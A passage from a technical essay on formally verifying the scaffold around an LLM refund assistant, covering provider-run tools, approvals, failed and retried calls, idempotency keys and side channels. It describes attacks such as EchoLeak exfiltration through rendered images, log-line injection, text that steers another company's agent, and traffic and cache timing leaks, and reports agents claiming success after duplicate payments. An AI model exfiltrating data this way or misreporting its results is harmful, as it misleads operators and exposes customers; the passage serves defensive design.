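The first is a safety property of the scaffold, and a verifier can prove it like any other, for all tickets and all earlier answers. It is easiest if a single small function builds every request and takes nothing from outside except the text of the conversation:

```
request := build(ticket, left)
assert: request enables no provider-run tool
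answer  := call_model(request)
```

The assertion must cover more than the `tools` field. In one of Schmid and Cocirio's examples, the request specifies an agent and a remote environment but no tools, yet the agent can clone and search a public code repository as instructed because the service provides built-in tools. Anthropic's managed agents and OpenAI's Agents API let customers configure tools on an agent instead of in each request. If the scaffold refers to such an agent, the proof also depends on configuration outside the scaffold's code, and an administrator might change that configuration between two tickets.

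Checking only the first request isn't enough either, because Anthropic's *MCP connector* mentions a test feature for adding a remote server partway through a conversation. The full list of request parameters in OpenAI's *Create a model response* is the right starting point for writing the assertion, and the safest form is an allowlist that rejects every parameter the scaffold doesn't need.

Text from outside can also reach the wrong field. If the scaffold builds the request by pasting the ticket between quotation marks, a ticket that contains a quotation mark can end the text early and add a field, possibly one that enables a tool. The proof must therefore treat the ticket as arbitrary, like the answer. The same problem arises if the scaffold lets the model configure a sub-agent, because "havoc answer" then includes every possible list of tools.

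An instruction in the prompt not to use a tool doesn't satisfy the first statement, because the model can still call the tool. Anthropic says in its documentation that programmers can use the prompt to influence how readily its model calls connected tools.

The second statement is about the provider's servers, which the customer can't inspect, so it belongs in the trusted base. It is part of effect exclusivity, the assumption that every external event the model can cause passes through the interface the proof covers.

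### Restricting what the tools can reach

Some assistants do need the tools. In that case the programmer can restrict where the tools connect and what the credentials permit.

Anthropic's web tools accept a list of allowed domains. An entry for `example.com` covers all its subdomains. For page fetching, the filter compares only domains, and an entry with a path never matches, so you cannot allow just one page of a site. If a permitted domain hosts forms or pages that strangers control, the model can still send data to those strangers. Schmid and Cocirio show finer control in Google's sandbox, where the request lists the permitted domains and attaches an access token to each. A later request can immediately replace the rules for the same sandbox, so the proof has to establish the rules for every request.

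Both Anthropic and OpenAI let the programmer choose which of a remote server's tools to enable. A list of permitted tools is safer than a list of forbidden ones. Anthropic enables every tool by default, and if the configuration names a tool that doesn't exist, the interface logs a warning on Anthropic's side and returns no error. If the programmer forbids `make_payment` but the tool is named `create_payment`, the tool stays enabled and the response contains no sign of the mistake. With a list of permitted tools, the same mistake would leave a useful tool disabled, which somebody would soon notice.

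An MCP server can also change its tools at any time. A test version of Anthropic's connector can pin the list, so that the model keeps receiving the recorded names, descriptions and input formats. But pinning doesn't prevent changes in what the server does when it receives a call. A tool called `get_payment` could start making payments without any change to its name or inputs.

Restricting the credential avoids this problem if the service enforces the restriction. If the token in the request permits only reading past payments, the payment service refuses every attempt to pay, whatever the tool is called. The verifier then has to prove that every request contains this token and no stronger one. OpenAI's interface makes this easier because it doesn't store the token, so the scaffold has to send it each time and the verifier can see where it comes from. The verifier also has to rule out stronger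 credentials anywhere else the model could get them, including the prompt and files in a container that the provider keeps.

### Approval before the payment

OpenAI's approval setting puts a check back in front of the event. With approvals on, the model's request to a remote server comes back to the scaffold as an item with the tool's name and its arguments. The scaffold then answers yes or no in a new request. For the refund assistant, the scaffold could treat the item as it treats any other proposal:

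```
1  atomically:
2      ok := 0 < x ≤ min(100, 1000 − spent)
3      if ok:  spent := spent + x
4  if ok:  send approval   else:  send refusal
```

If `spent` is 960 and the model asks for 80 euros, the scaffold refuses and the total stays at 960. If the model asks for 30, the scaffold books 30 and sends the approval, and the payment happens during the next call. The invariant from the program with two workers, "paid + reserved = spent, and spent ≤ 1000", still holds, because the 30 euros count as reserved until the payment service pays them. The abstract version of that next call must allow one payment of 30 euros and no others.

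This proof assumes that OpenAI's servers run the tool only after an approval, with exactly the arguments shown, and at most once per approval. Retries can make the tool run more than once. The proof also assumes that the remote server pays the amount requested. The approval setting can exempt individual tools, so the verifier has to confirm that no payment tool is exempt.

Anthropic's connector has only two settings for each tool, which control whether the tool is enabled and whether its description is loaded later. Neither can require approval for an individual call. When a person has to confirm a change, Anthropic recommends disabling the tools that write. The scaffold can then offer the model a payment tool that the scaffold runs itself.

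### Putting the events into the proof

If the provider must be able to pay without asking, the abstract call has to include those payments. Unrestricted payments in E₀ make the claim unprovable, as before, but the shop can prove more if the payment service limits the token.

Suppose the connector's token can pay out at most 200 euros in total, and the scaffold pays through a different token. We change the 1000 in line 1 to 800 and add a proof-only variable, `remote`, which totals the payments made with the connector's token. The invariant is "paid = spent + remote, and spent ≤ 800, and remote ≤ 200".

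1. All three amounts are 0 at the start, so the invariant holds.
2. During a call, the provider may trigger any number of payments. Each one adds the same amount to `paid` and to `remote`, and the payment service refuses any that would take `remote` above 200.
3. After the call, lines 4 to 6 add x to `paid` and to `spent`, and the test in line 4 keeps `spent` at or below 800.

It follows that paid ≤ 1000, but the shop can't use money reserved for one route on the other. If the connector never pays anything, customers get at most 800 euros. We still have to show that the payment service enforces the 200-euro limit across all calls that use the token, including simultaneous ones. A limit of 200 euros per call wouldn't be enough, because ten tickets could then lead to 2,000 euros of payments.

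### What the records establish

Providers report what their tools did. Anthropic's response contains a block for each call of a server tool and another with its result. OpenAI's response includes an item for every call to a remote server, with the arguments, the output and any error. OpenAI keeps this data for 30 days if the customer lets it store responses, unless the customer's organization has a zero data retention agreement.

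These records let the shop find out that the payment of 80 euros took place. They are weaker evidence of exactly what happened at the other end, because the output in a record is the text that the remote server sent back. A server could report one payment and make two, so the shop should compare the record with the payment service's own statement. The scaffold also cannot read a record if the response containing it never arrives.

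When Anthropic's interface postpones a server tool, the request for the tool appears in one response and its result in a later one. A scaffold that adds up requested payments would count payments that haven't been made yet, and one that looks for the request and result in the same response would miss the payment. The scaffold has to match requests to results by identifier across the whole conversation.

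Even a complete and accurate record doesn't prevent the event it describes. The total went over the limit in step 3 of the payment example. Recovering the 80 euros the next day would reduce the shop's loss but wouldn't make the claim true. A check protects a safety property only if the event can't occur until the check has passed.

With a complete record of every call, the shop can still prove a weaker claim, that payments stop after the first call that takes the total to the limit or beyond. It can do this if the scaffold handles one ticket at a time, reads the record after each call and adds any payment by the connector to `spent`, and leaves the connector out of the request whenever `left` is zero or less. In the example, `spent` becomes 1,040 and the next value of `left` is −40, so line 4 rejects every further refund. Leaving the connector out is also necessary because the connector could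 otherwise pay on the next ticket, when the request enables it again. The claim doesn't limit how much the call that reaches the limit may pay.

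## Calls that run late, fail or never return

The shop can read the provider's record of payments only if a response arrives. Modeling the call as "havoc answer" assumes that one does, because the abstract call always returns instantly.

### How a call can end

The providers' documentation describes several endings.

- A complete response arrives with HTTP status 200, the code for success. Its answer may be empty, because Anthropic's models sometimes end their turn after two or three tokens without any content. It may also be unfinished, because a request that uses server tools pauses after ten rounds by default and expects the scaffold to send it back.
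- The provider refuses to answer. Anthropic also sends refusals with status 200, so only the stop reason distinguishes them.
- The provider sends an error status. Anthropic's *Claude API errors* lists 401 for an expired key, 429 for an exceeded rate or spending limit, 500 for an internal fault and 529 for overload, among others. The client library turns these into exceptions.
- The stream breaks. If the scaffold receives the answer piece by piece, status 200 comes first and an error can follow. According to Anthropic's *Streaming messages*, a complete stream ends with a `message_stop` event, so a scaffold that checks only the status may mistake half an answer for a whole one.
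- The client gives up while the provider continues. OpenAI offers a background mode for long tasks, in which a response keeps running after the connection drops.
- The call never ends. In September 2026 some background requests to OpenAI stayed in the state "queued" and never ran. Mark G. (2026), in *Responses API background mode*, a reply on OpenAI's forum, confirmed an outage and advised users to submit stuck requests again. OpenAI's sample code checks a queued request every two seconds with no upper limit, so a scaffold that copied it would have kept waiting.

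"Havoc answer" covers the first ending, and the second if T is the whole response object. It covers none of the others.

### Lines that never run

One repair for the race between two workers was to lock the row `spent` for the whole call:

```
1  lock(row)
2  left   := 1000 − spent
3  answer := call_model(ticket, left)
4  action := parse(answer)
5  if action is Refund(x) and 0 < x ≤ min(100, left):
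6      pay(x)
7      spent := spent + x
8  unlock(row)
```

Suppose we want to prove that no worker holds the lock while it waits for its next ticket. This is easy with "havoc answer" in line 3, because every path reaches line 8. But if the provider sends status 529, the client library raises an exception in line 3 and the program skips line 8. If a supervising program catches the exception and gives the worker another ticket, the row stays locked and all workers wait at line 1. The verifier confirmed this safety property only because the abstract call can't fail.

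The programmer can move line 8 into a `finally` block, which runs however the preceding lines end. The verifier needs a failing path as well:

```
havoc failed
if failed:  raise error
havoc answer
```

With these lines, it reports the missing unlock.

A skipped ledger update is harder to repair. Suppose that a connector may pay during the call and that the scaffold books its payments afterwards:

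```
1  answer := call_model(request)
2  spent  := spent + payments_recorded(answer)
```

If `spent` is 860 and the connector pays 80 euros, but the stream breaks before the record arrives, line 2 doesn't run. The shop has paid 940 euros, but the scaffold still counts 140 as left. A `finally` block doesn't help, because the scaffold never received the amount.

The scaffold can instead book the worst case in advance. If the payment service lets the connector pay at most 100 euros per ticket, the scaffold adds 100 to `spent` before the call, or leaves the connector out of the request if less than 100 remains. After a complete response, it subtracts what the connector didn't use. After a failure, the 100 euros stay booked until somebody compares the ledger with the payment service's statement. This keeps `paid ≤ spent` true even if the payment goes out after the scaffold has given up.

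### Partial and total correctness

A proof of partial correctness shows that if a program finishes, its result meets the requirement. A proof of total correctness also shows that the program finishes. If line 3 of the locked program never returns, that run has no state after the call, so every claim about that state is vacuously true of the run.

Invariants still hold when a call never returns, but promises like "every ticket eventually gets an answer" do not. "Every ticket gets an answer within a minute" is formally a safety property, because a violation can be detected once the minute is over. But it depends on the clock, and "havoc answer" leaves the clock unchanged, so the abstract program answers every ticket instantly and the verifier misses late answers. If we add the clock to the write set, the verifier finds them.

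Some recent guarantees for agents explicitly separate the two kinds of claim. In *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026), the main theorem keeps an agent's actions within the task its user approved, but doesn't require the agent to find a plan or terminate. A second theorem, about success, applies only once the agent closes the task. Zhu and Wang also note that their checker can block work, since it refuses an action when evidence is incomplete.

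A deadline is easier to prove if a program outside the call enforces it. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a program, the Airlock, that executes an agent's tool call only after checking a proof that the call respects an agreed contract. The contract's clauses hold at every instant, including while an action is under way. If the agent hasn't reached the goal by the deadline (30 days in the paper's travel example), the Airlock ends the contract and refunds the money it holds, without needing the agent's cooperation.

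The refund assistant could use a separate timer that sends a ticket to an employee if it has no answer after ten minutes. We can then prove that every ticket either gets an answer or reaches an employee's inbox, as long as the timer and the inbox work. The proof doesn't cover whether the employee replies.

### A stub that makes every proof succeed

CBMC's option assume-false gives a function without code a body that contains only `assume(false)`. An assumption makes the verifier discard every run in which its condition is false, so no run continues past the call. The CProver manual describes using such bodies for functions that never return, such as one that ends the program.

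With this stub in place of `call_model`, every assertion after the call passes. The verifier would confirm "spent ≤ 1000", "spent = 7", and the safety of a program that pays whatever the model requests. Of the widened call's outcomes, the stub has only "no end", so it leaves out every run in which the real call returns.

An ordinary mistake can have the same effect. Suppose a programmer adds two assumptions after the havoc, one that the answer's amount exceeds 100 and another that it doesn't. Each may look reasonable in its own file, but together they exclude every answer.

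To detect this, we can temporarily put `assert(false)` after the call and run the verifier. The assertion should fail. If it passes, the verifier examined no run that reaches that line. The same check is useful in the error handler, where a passing `assert(false)` shows that the abstract call never fails.

### Locks and permissions that expire

Many lock services grant a lock only for a limited time, called a lease, so that other workers don't wait forever if the worker holding the lock crashes. Suppose the lease lasts 30 seconds, a model call takes 45, and the shop has already paid 950 euros.

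1. At second 0, worker A takes the lock, computes `left` = 50 and sends its request.
2. At second 30, A's lease ends. Worker B takes the lock, also computes `left` = 50 and sends its request.
3. At second 45, A's call returns Refund(40). A pays, and `spent` becomes 990.
4. At second 75, B's call returns Refund(40). B compares it with its old value of `left` and pays, which brings the total to 1,030.

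The proof for the locked program left `spent` out of the write set because no other program could change it during the call. That was true only for calls shorter than the lease. An abstract program without a clock can't express this condition, so the verifier can't report that it fails.

Model calls often last longer than 30 seconds. Anthropic's client library allows ten minutes for a request without streaming, and OpenAI says its reasoning models can take several minutes. *Background mode requests stuck in ‘in_progress’ for 30+ minutes*, a single forum complaint, describes a much longer delay for a prompt that normally took two to three minutes.

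A 20-second limit in the client may not help, because the limit can apply to each attempt separately, and three 20-second attempts outlast the lease. Anthropic's library retries connection errors, rate limits and server errors twice by default, pausing before each retry. According to an answer on Microsoft Learn, the libraries for Azure OpenAI also retry twice, including after a timeout status.

A better repair is for the lock service to number its leases. When B takes the lock, it writes its lease number, say 8, into the row. The database accepts a booking only if the row still contains the worker's own lease number, so when A tries to book with number 7 at second 45, the database rejects the booking. With this repair, the scaffold must book before it pays, because the database can't reverse a payment. The program with the atomic test in the two-worker example is simpler. It compares x with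 the current value of `spent`, so it needs no lock, and its proof doesn't involve time.

Other facts expire in the same way. The fact "now is before the expiry time" is never stable, because time passes during every call, whereas "the sale has started" remains true. If the shop refunds in dollars at an exchange rate valid for one minute, the scaffold has to check the clock again after the call and fetch a new rate if the old one has expired.

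Credentials that expire during a call can affect both progress and safety. If the scaffold's payment token expires, the payment service rejects the refund. The total stays within the limit, but the customer gets nothing until somebody renews the token. Safety can fail when the scaffold checks a person's authority only before the call. Suppose an employee may approve large refunds until 17:00. The scaffold checks this at 16:59, asks the model to write a letter, and pays at 17:01. The claim that every large refund has a valid approval at the moment of payment is then false, even though the model's answer was harmless and no other program changed any data.

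### Spending on long calls

A customer can also write a ticket that leads the model to reason for a long time, and the shop pays for it. If the claim is that the shop spends at most 500 euros a month on model calls, the write set should include the variable `cost`, with the restriction that each call adds at most c euros.

c is the most that a single attempt can cost, including the prompt, the reasoning and any server tools, multiplied by the maximum number of attempts. If an attempt costs at most 20 cents and the library may make three, c is 60 cents. The scaffold may send a request only if `cost` + 0.60 ≤ 500, and it should record the 60 cents before sending, for the same reason as with the connector's payments. The calculation assumes that failed attempts can cost as much as successful ones. This is cautious, but some failed attempts do cost money. According to its documentation from September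 2025, Anthropic charged for the output up to the point where a refusal cut it off.

Paused turns can add more searching. Anthropic's sample code sends a paused response back to the model, making at most five requests in total. At ten rounds per request, one ticket can cause 50 rounds of searching.

The provider's spending limit can't replace this test if the shop also cares about progress. When an organization reaches its enforced limit at OpenAI, requests fail with status 429 across all its projects, and OpenAI's guide to error codes warns that retrying won't restore access. A customer who drives up the refund assistant's spending could therefore stop the shop's other assistants. A scaffold that treats every 429 as a temporary rate limit may keep retrying until the next month.

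### What a timeout tells the caller

Suppose the payment service limits the connector to 100 euros per payment, and the shop wants to give each ticket at most 100 euros.

1. The model requests a payment of 80 euros, and the payment service makes it.
2. The client's time limit passes before the response arrives.
3. The client sends the same request again. The new attempt contains no record of the first one, and the model again requests 80 euros.
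4. The response arrives with a record of one payment of 80 euros.

The customer has received 160 euros in two payments, each within the service's limit, although the scaffold's code contains only one call. A proof that assumes the abstract call makes at most one payment of up to 100 euros doesn't cover this run. With two automatic retries, three payments are possible.

OpenAI's guide to error codes recommends waiting briefly and retrying after a timeout, which is sensible when the call only produces text. When the call can make a payment, the scaffold first has to find out whether the payment went through, and the timeout doesn't show this. The request may never have reached the provider, which OpenAI's help page lists as a possible cause. It may still be on its way, or the payment may have gone through and only the response was lost.

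Li (2026) proves in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* that having the scaffold look up the payment before it retries isn't enough for a write that can't recognize repeats, unless a bound on the delay is known. The proof compares two situations that look identical to the caller.

1. In the first, the payment never happens. Any method that completes the refund within time T must send the payment again before T.
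2. In the second, the original payment is still in flight and takes effect only after T, plus the time a lookup needs to show it.
3. Until then, every lookup returns the same result in both situations. The method therefore also sends the payment again in the second.
4. The original payment then takes effect as well, and the customer has received it twice.

If payments are known to take at most two minutes, the scaffold can wait that long, allow for the lookup's delay and then check. Li writes that few services document such a bound.

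A scaffold that never retries is meant to make each payment at most once, and the customer may get nothing. A scaffold that retries until it receives an acknowledgement makes each payment at least once, provided that the service eventually answers. "At most once" is a safety property, while "at least once" requires something to happen, so the claim about the 1,000 euros needs only "at most once". Even a scaffold that never retries can pay twice if the network delivers one request twice.

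### Idempotency keys

An idempotency key is a label that the client attaches to a request. The service carries out at most one request with a given key and answers any repeat with the original result. If the scaffold resends a payment request with the same key until it gets an acknowledgement, the service makes the payment exactly once, even if the original request is still in flight when the scaffold retries.

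Li tested nine models in a sandbox of six simulated services. After a lost acknowledgement, the stronger models checked before retrying and duplicated the action in only 0.5% of runs. They duplicated it in 56% of runs when the original request was still in flight, and in 74% when the network delivered a request twice. In a test with four models, letting every write accept an idempotency key reduced the duplication rate for requests still in flight from 61% to 9%. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key caused a duplicate. Most of the remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the first attempt without a key.

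Waiting worked worse when delays varied widely. Waiting up to an hour produced exactly one effect in 84% of runs and took 50 simulated minutes on average. Keys, attached automatically by the surrounding software, produced exactly one effect in 94% of runs and took 1.5 minutes. Li injected the faults deliberately, so these rates don't show how often duplicates occur in ordinary use. Agents reported success in 90% of the runs with a duplicate, so the model's report is poor evidence that nothing went wrong.

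Whether the key prevents a duplicate refund depends on how the scaffold chooses it. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and a time interval. This is weak for refunds because a retry in the next interval gets a new key, and so does a second model answer with a different amount. The ticket number is a better key if each ticket can lead to only one refund. The payment company Stripe, whose rules Li's sandbox copies, rejects a repeated key with a different amount, so a second answer of Refund(70) would change nothing.

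The model shouldn't choose the key for a retry. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) gave models a valid key and sometimes showed them an invalid one as well. Without the invalid key, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna retried correctly in all 40 trials. When the prompt described the invalid key as a "Candidate recovery key", Luna used the valid key in 10 trials, used the invalid one in 11, and left the matter unresolved in the other 19. Two stronger versions of GPT-5.6 made no mistakes, but a proof for arbitrary answers has to cover answers like Luna's. The test covered four software tasks and wordings that the researchers chose.

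*RetryBench* also states precisely when a retry is justified:

```
retry allowed  ⇔  the key protects the repeat,
               or in every situation that fits the observations
                  the original attempt has ended without effect
```

The key stops the service from carrying out a request twice only if the repeat has the same operation and content and the service still has the key stored. The simulated service keeps keys for 24 hours. After that, it might carry out the request again.

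These rules also solve a problem left over from the atomic program, for payments that the scaffold makes itself. In that program, if a worker crashed after booking a refund but before paying it, the customer had to wait. If the atomic step also stores the ticket number and the amount, another worker can send the payment with the same key, whether or not the first worker had already sent it.

With a connector, the model's provider sends the payment, and the scaffold may be unable to attach a key. The scaffold should then switch off automatic retries for this call. It can also request a separate payment token for each ticket, with a total limit of 100 euros per token enforced by the payment service. In the example, the service would refuse the second payment of 80 euros. The limit doesn't prevent all duplicates, since two payments of 40 euros would still pass.

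### The widened outcomes

A client timeout doesn't fit the earlier description of a call, in which everything the call does happens before the scaffold resumes. The provider may still be working when the scaffold handles the next ticket. We therefore need another outcome, "abandoned", in which the scaffold resumes without a value and a leftover process may go on changing variables in W and emitting events from E₀.

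Cancelling doesn't reliably stop that process. According to OpenAI's guide to background mode, closing the connection cancels an ordinary response. OpenAI's *Cancel a response* describes a separate command that works only for background responses. Bedhiafi (2025), a volunteer moderator on Microsoft's forum, describes cancellation in Microsoft's version of the service as best effort and warns that a job may still complete. The provider also has no control over a payment request that has already reached another company.

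| Outcome | Examples | What the proof must show |
|---|---|---|
| return | answer, empty answer, refusal, paused turn | the code after the call is correct for every possible response |
| fail | error status, error in the stream | the error handler releases locks and keeps the invariant, even if events occurred before the error |
| abandoned | client timeout, lost connection | the same as for "fail", and every later line keeps the invariant while the leftover process runs |
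| no end | request that stays queued | invariants hold during the wait, and a program outside the call enforces any deadline |

If the property or the scaffold depends on time, the clock belongs in W for all four outcomes. If the client library retries, one line of the scaffold represents several widened calls, and an abandoned attempt may overlap with the next one. A limit on payments or costs therefore has to cover all attempts together.

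## Readers reached without the checked return value

When a stream breaks off, the scaffold records a failed call, but a customer who was watching has already read half an answer. Allowing for other writers, payments and failures doesn't account for what the customer learned, because no variable has changed and no money has moved. The observation condition requires that nobody learn anything by a route missing from the description. It fails if a text reaches somebody without passing the scaffold's check. It can also fail when nobody receives any text, if the timing, length or number of messages reveals something.

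### A promise of 400 euros

Most chat programs show an answer while the model is still producing it because users usually prefer immediate feedback, according to *Whisper Leak* (2025), a post on Microsoft's security blog. Suppose the refund assistant does the same. The shop has paid out 300 euros so far, and a customer complains about a broken coffee machine.

| Step | What happens | Total paid | What the customer has read |
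|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | line 2: the scaffold sends the request | 300 | nothing |
| 2 | the first part of the answer arrives | 300 | "We're sorry. We will refund you 400 euros." |
| 3 | the call returns, and the answer ends with Refund(400) | 300 | the same |
| 4 | line 4: 400 > 100, so the scaffold refuses | 300 | the same |

The invariant "paid = spent, and spent ≤ 1000" holds at every step, but the customer has still read a promise, made in the shop's name, that the shop's program will not carry out.

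The scaffold must hold the text back until line 4 has run, but that isn't enough, because the text and the action can disagree. If the answer contains a promise of 400 euros and ends with Refund(40), the test succeeds, the shop pays 40 euros, and the scaffold then displays the promise. A typed action with an explanation field has the same problem. The scaffold checks the amount but shows the explanation without checking it, and the explanation may include a promise that the other 360 euros will follow on Friday.

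A filter that searches for amounts above 100 would miss "four hundred" and "the full price". To get a proof, the scaffold has to write the message itself:

```
4  if action is Refund(x) and 0 < x ≤ min(100, left):
5      pay(x)
6      spent := spent + x
7      show("We have refunded " + x + " euros.")
8  else:
9      show("We have passed your request to an employee.")
```

We can now prove that the shop has paid every refund the assistant announces, provided that `pay` returns only after the payment service has confirmed the payment. But the shop loses the conversation, which may be why it wanted a language model. A shop that keeps the conversation can test how often the model's replies contain false promises, but it can't prove that they never do.

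### A company held to its chatbot's words

Such a promise can cost money even if the refund procedure works as designed. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerns Jake Moffatt, who booked flights after a death in the family. The chatbot on Air Canada's website told him that travellers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. The chatbot linked to a page with the actual policy, which did not allow applications after the trip. Air Canada refused the refund.

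The airline argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot told the customer. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the company responsible for everything on its website, whether it comes from a static page or a chatbot. It also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the website against another. Moffatt had paid 1,630.36 Canadian dollars for flights that would have cost 979.48 at the reduced fare. The tribunal awarded the difference of 650.88 dollars, and interest and fees brought the total to 812.02.

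The decision is a limited precedent. It comes from a tribunal, not a court, as Business Law Today notes. Air Canada provided no information about the nature of its chatbot, so the case doesn't show that a language model wrote the text. The claim succeeded partly because Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot and wouldn't otherwise have flown at the last minute at full fare, so a customer of our shop who reads the promise of 400 euros and does nothing has a weaker case than one who buys a new machine because of it.

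If a proof is meant to cover all the money the shop pays its customers, such an order would count as a payment that never passes line 4, caused by model-written text that the proof left out. The 1,000-euro limit would then apply only to what the assistant itself pays.

### Text that other programs read

The program that displays text on a screen also reads it. When a browser displays a formatted answer, it loads the images by sending a request to each image's address. If the model chose the address, it chose where the request goes and what information the address contains.

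EchoLeak, a flaw that Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is an example of this. Copilot can read a company's internal data, and Fortune (2025) reported that attackers could have used the flaw to obtain emails, spreadsheets and chats. According to Radware, the data leaked when the user's interface displayed attacker-controlled content, whereas in ShadowLeak it leaked from the provider's servers. TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot targeted in first “zero-click” attack on an AI agent* reports that the flaw had a severity of 9.3 out of 10 and that Microsoft fixed it on its servers in May 2025. SecurityWeek reported that Microsoft rated the flaw critical in its advisory and told customers they didn't need to do anything. Microsoft told Fortune that no customers were affected.

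A verifier that replaces the model with "havoc answer" covers every text that the assistant might show, but it misses the leak if the proof leaves out what happens after the text appears. To include the display program, we let the event show(text) cause an event fetch(a) for every address a that the program would load from the text. The claim that no customer data leaves the shop then fails immediately for an arbitrary text. It holds again if the scaffold displays answers as plain text or allows only complete addresses from a fixed list. The proof still assumes that the browser treats the text as plain.

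The official record of EchoLeak, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711*, assigns it to a general class of weakness in which one program's output contains elements that have a special meaning for the next. The same mistake is common in log files. Suppose the scaffold writes each answer to a log, alongside lines such as "PAID 40, ticket 17", and the shop's bookkeeping program adds up these lines. An answer that contains a line break followed by "PAID 400, ticket 18" makes that program count a payment that never took place. Terminals can also interpret some character sequences as commands to move the cursor or erase text, so an employee who views the log in a terminal may not see what the file contains. The scaffold should encode line breaks and control characters before writing. If the scaffold reads the log again, the log also belongs in the write set.

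The reader may be another organization's agent. Suppose the model can propose SendMessage(courier, text), and the scaffold checks only that the recipient is the shop's usual courier. The text might ask the courier's agent to collect a parcel and bill the shop 400 euros. If that agent acts on messages from the shop, the model has caused an expense through an action that the scaffold approved. If the message is instead a form with fixed fields, such as a parcel number and a date, the scaffold can check everything that the courier's agent will read.

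### The provider as a reader

The model's provider reads every request before the model answers. Ciliberto and colleagues point out that an external inference service receives whatever the agent sends it, even if every tool call needs an accepted proof. They leave it to the parties to decide whether the provider is an intended recipient. If it isn't, they suggest running the model on a machine under the required access controls, or in a confidential computing environment, which shields a computation from the machine's operator.

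If the provider retains a request for 30 days, an employee, an intruder or someone with a court order may read it long after the scaffold has closed the ticket. A proof about the scaffold can't rule this out, but it can establish what the provider receives from send(request) in line 2. The claim "no request contains a customer's bank details" concerns only the code that builds requests, so a verifier can check it the same way it checks that no request enables a provider-run tool.

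Some systems openly exclude these readers. Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *KAIROS*, describe a monitor that holds back an agent's file and network operations until a policy, a person or a second model has decided about them. It doesn't hold back the agent's response to the person who gave it the task, because harm from the response text alone is outside their attacker model. The monitor could therefore stop an unauthorized payment of 400 euros, but not the promise of that payment. They also treat the connection to the model provider as internal and assume that the provider doesn't collude with the attacker.

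### Why a new event repairs the text case

Enlarging the write set alone doesn't repair the proof. The refund assistant's state contains `spent`, `left` and `answer`, and none of these changes when the customer reads the promise. Even if the abstract call may change all of them arbitrarily, no state represents "the customer has read a promise of 400 euros", so we can't write down the claim that this never happens. Ciliberto and colleagues make the general point about their own contracts. If an action makes the world unsafe but leaves the modelled state unchanged, allowing more state changes can't help, because the state no longer describes the world.

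We therefore have to represent the reader, for example with an event show(text) or a variable that lists everything the customer has seen. For a streaming call, E₀, the set of events that may occur during the call, then contains show(text) for every possible text, and the verifier reports the run with the promise. If the scaffold holds the text back, E₀ contains no show events, and the remaining ones are all in the scaffold's code, where the verifier can examine them.

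The check works because the reader receives a value. The scaffold can hold a value and compare it with a rule before passing it on or blocking it, but it can't do this with a delay.

### What encrypted traffic reveals

Encryption hides a message's content but usually not its size. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) states that, with common ciphers, an encrypted message is as long as the original plus a constant. If a provider streams an answer one token at a time, anyone who can watch the connection learns each token's length and arrival time. *Structural Decomposability of Encrypted Traffic Side-Channel Leakage* (2026) describes the observer's record as a list of each packet's arrival time, length and direction.

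McDonald and Bar Or, both at Microsoft, tested whether this record reveals the subject of a conversation. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each one 100 times to 28 commercial models. They mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions from the website Quora. They trained three kinds of classifier on the sizes and arrival times of the encrypted packets, and kept 20 versions of the question for testing.

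Their score is 100% if the classifier ranks every conversation about money laundering above all others, and about 50% if it guesses. They write that 17 of the 28 models scored above 98%, but their table has 13 models at 98% or higher and 17 above 97%. The lowest score was 71%, for one of Amazon's models. For most models, the classifier did nearly as well with the sizes alone, and much worse with the times alone.

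The study became well known for a projection. If only one conversation in 10,000 concerned the topic, an observer could supposedly find 5 to 20% of these conversations for 17 of the models without a single false alarm. Microsoft cautions that the volume and diversity of its data limit such estimates, and this caveat matters more than it may seem. The table lists a precision of 10.5% several times for finding half of the conversations, which is what one false alarm among about 2,300 background questions would give. A precision of 100% then probably means no false alarms among 2,300, and a test of this size would usually find none even if the true rate were one in 10,000. At that rate, an observer who catches 20% of the relevant conversations would get five false alarms for every correct one, so only one flagged conversation in six would concern the topic. The experiment also used a single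 topic and single questions. It shows that the traffic carries information about the subject, but not how reliable mass surveillance would be.

OpenAI has since added a field called "obfuscation" with random text of varying length to each streamed piece, and Microsoft's Azure service followed. Mistral added a similar parameter, and xAI deployed a protection. According to CyberInsider's *Microsoft warns of Whisper Leak side channel on encrypted LLM traffic*, the other providers had declined to act or hadn't responded by November 2025.

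| Defence | Model | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | GPT-4o mini on Azure | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Sending five tokens at a time | GPT-4o mini at OpenAI | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Injecting fake packets | GPT-4o mini at OpenAI | 98.1% | 93.3% |

McDonald and Bar Or chose this model for the comparison because it resisted the defences. Sending tokens in groups worked much better for most other models. Microsoft, judging its own product, considers the remaining risk on Azure no longer practical. Random padding also leaves the arrival times unchanged. All three defences make the inference harder, but none makes the observer's record independent of the secret, which a proof would need.

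### Shared caches and shared machines

Many providers store the intermediate results for the beginning of a prompt and reuse them when another prompt begins the same way. The second answer then starts sooner, so even without watching anybody's connection, an observer can tell from the timing that somebody recently sent the same text.

*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025) compared response times for prompts that should be in the cache with those for prompts that shouldn't, and tested whether the difference was statistically significant. It detected caching at 8 of 17 providers, 7 of which shared the cache among all customers. In most cases, one earlier request was enough to produce a detectable difference. The tested chat models from OpenAI and Anthropic shared the cache only within an organization, as both companies' documentation states.

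Sharing the cache only within an organization keeps the shop's prompts apart from those of other companies, but all customers of the refund assistant use the shop's account. If the scaffold puts the ticket directly after fixed instructions, a customer who sends the same text as an earlier customer may get a faster reply. The scaffold can prevent this by starting each prompt with a secret identifier unique to the customer, but the shop then loses the savings from caching its instructions across customers.

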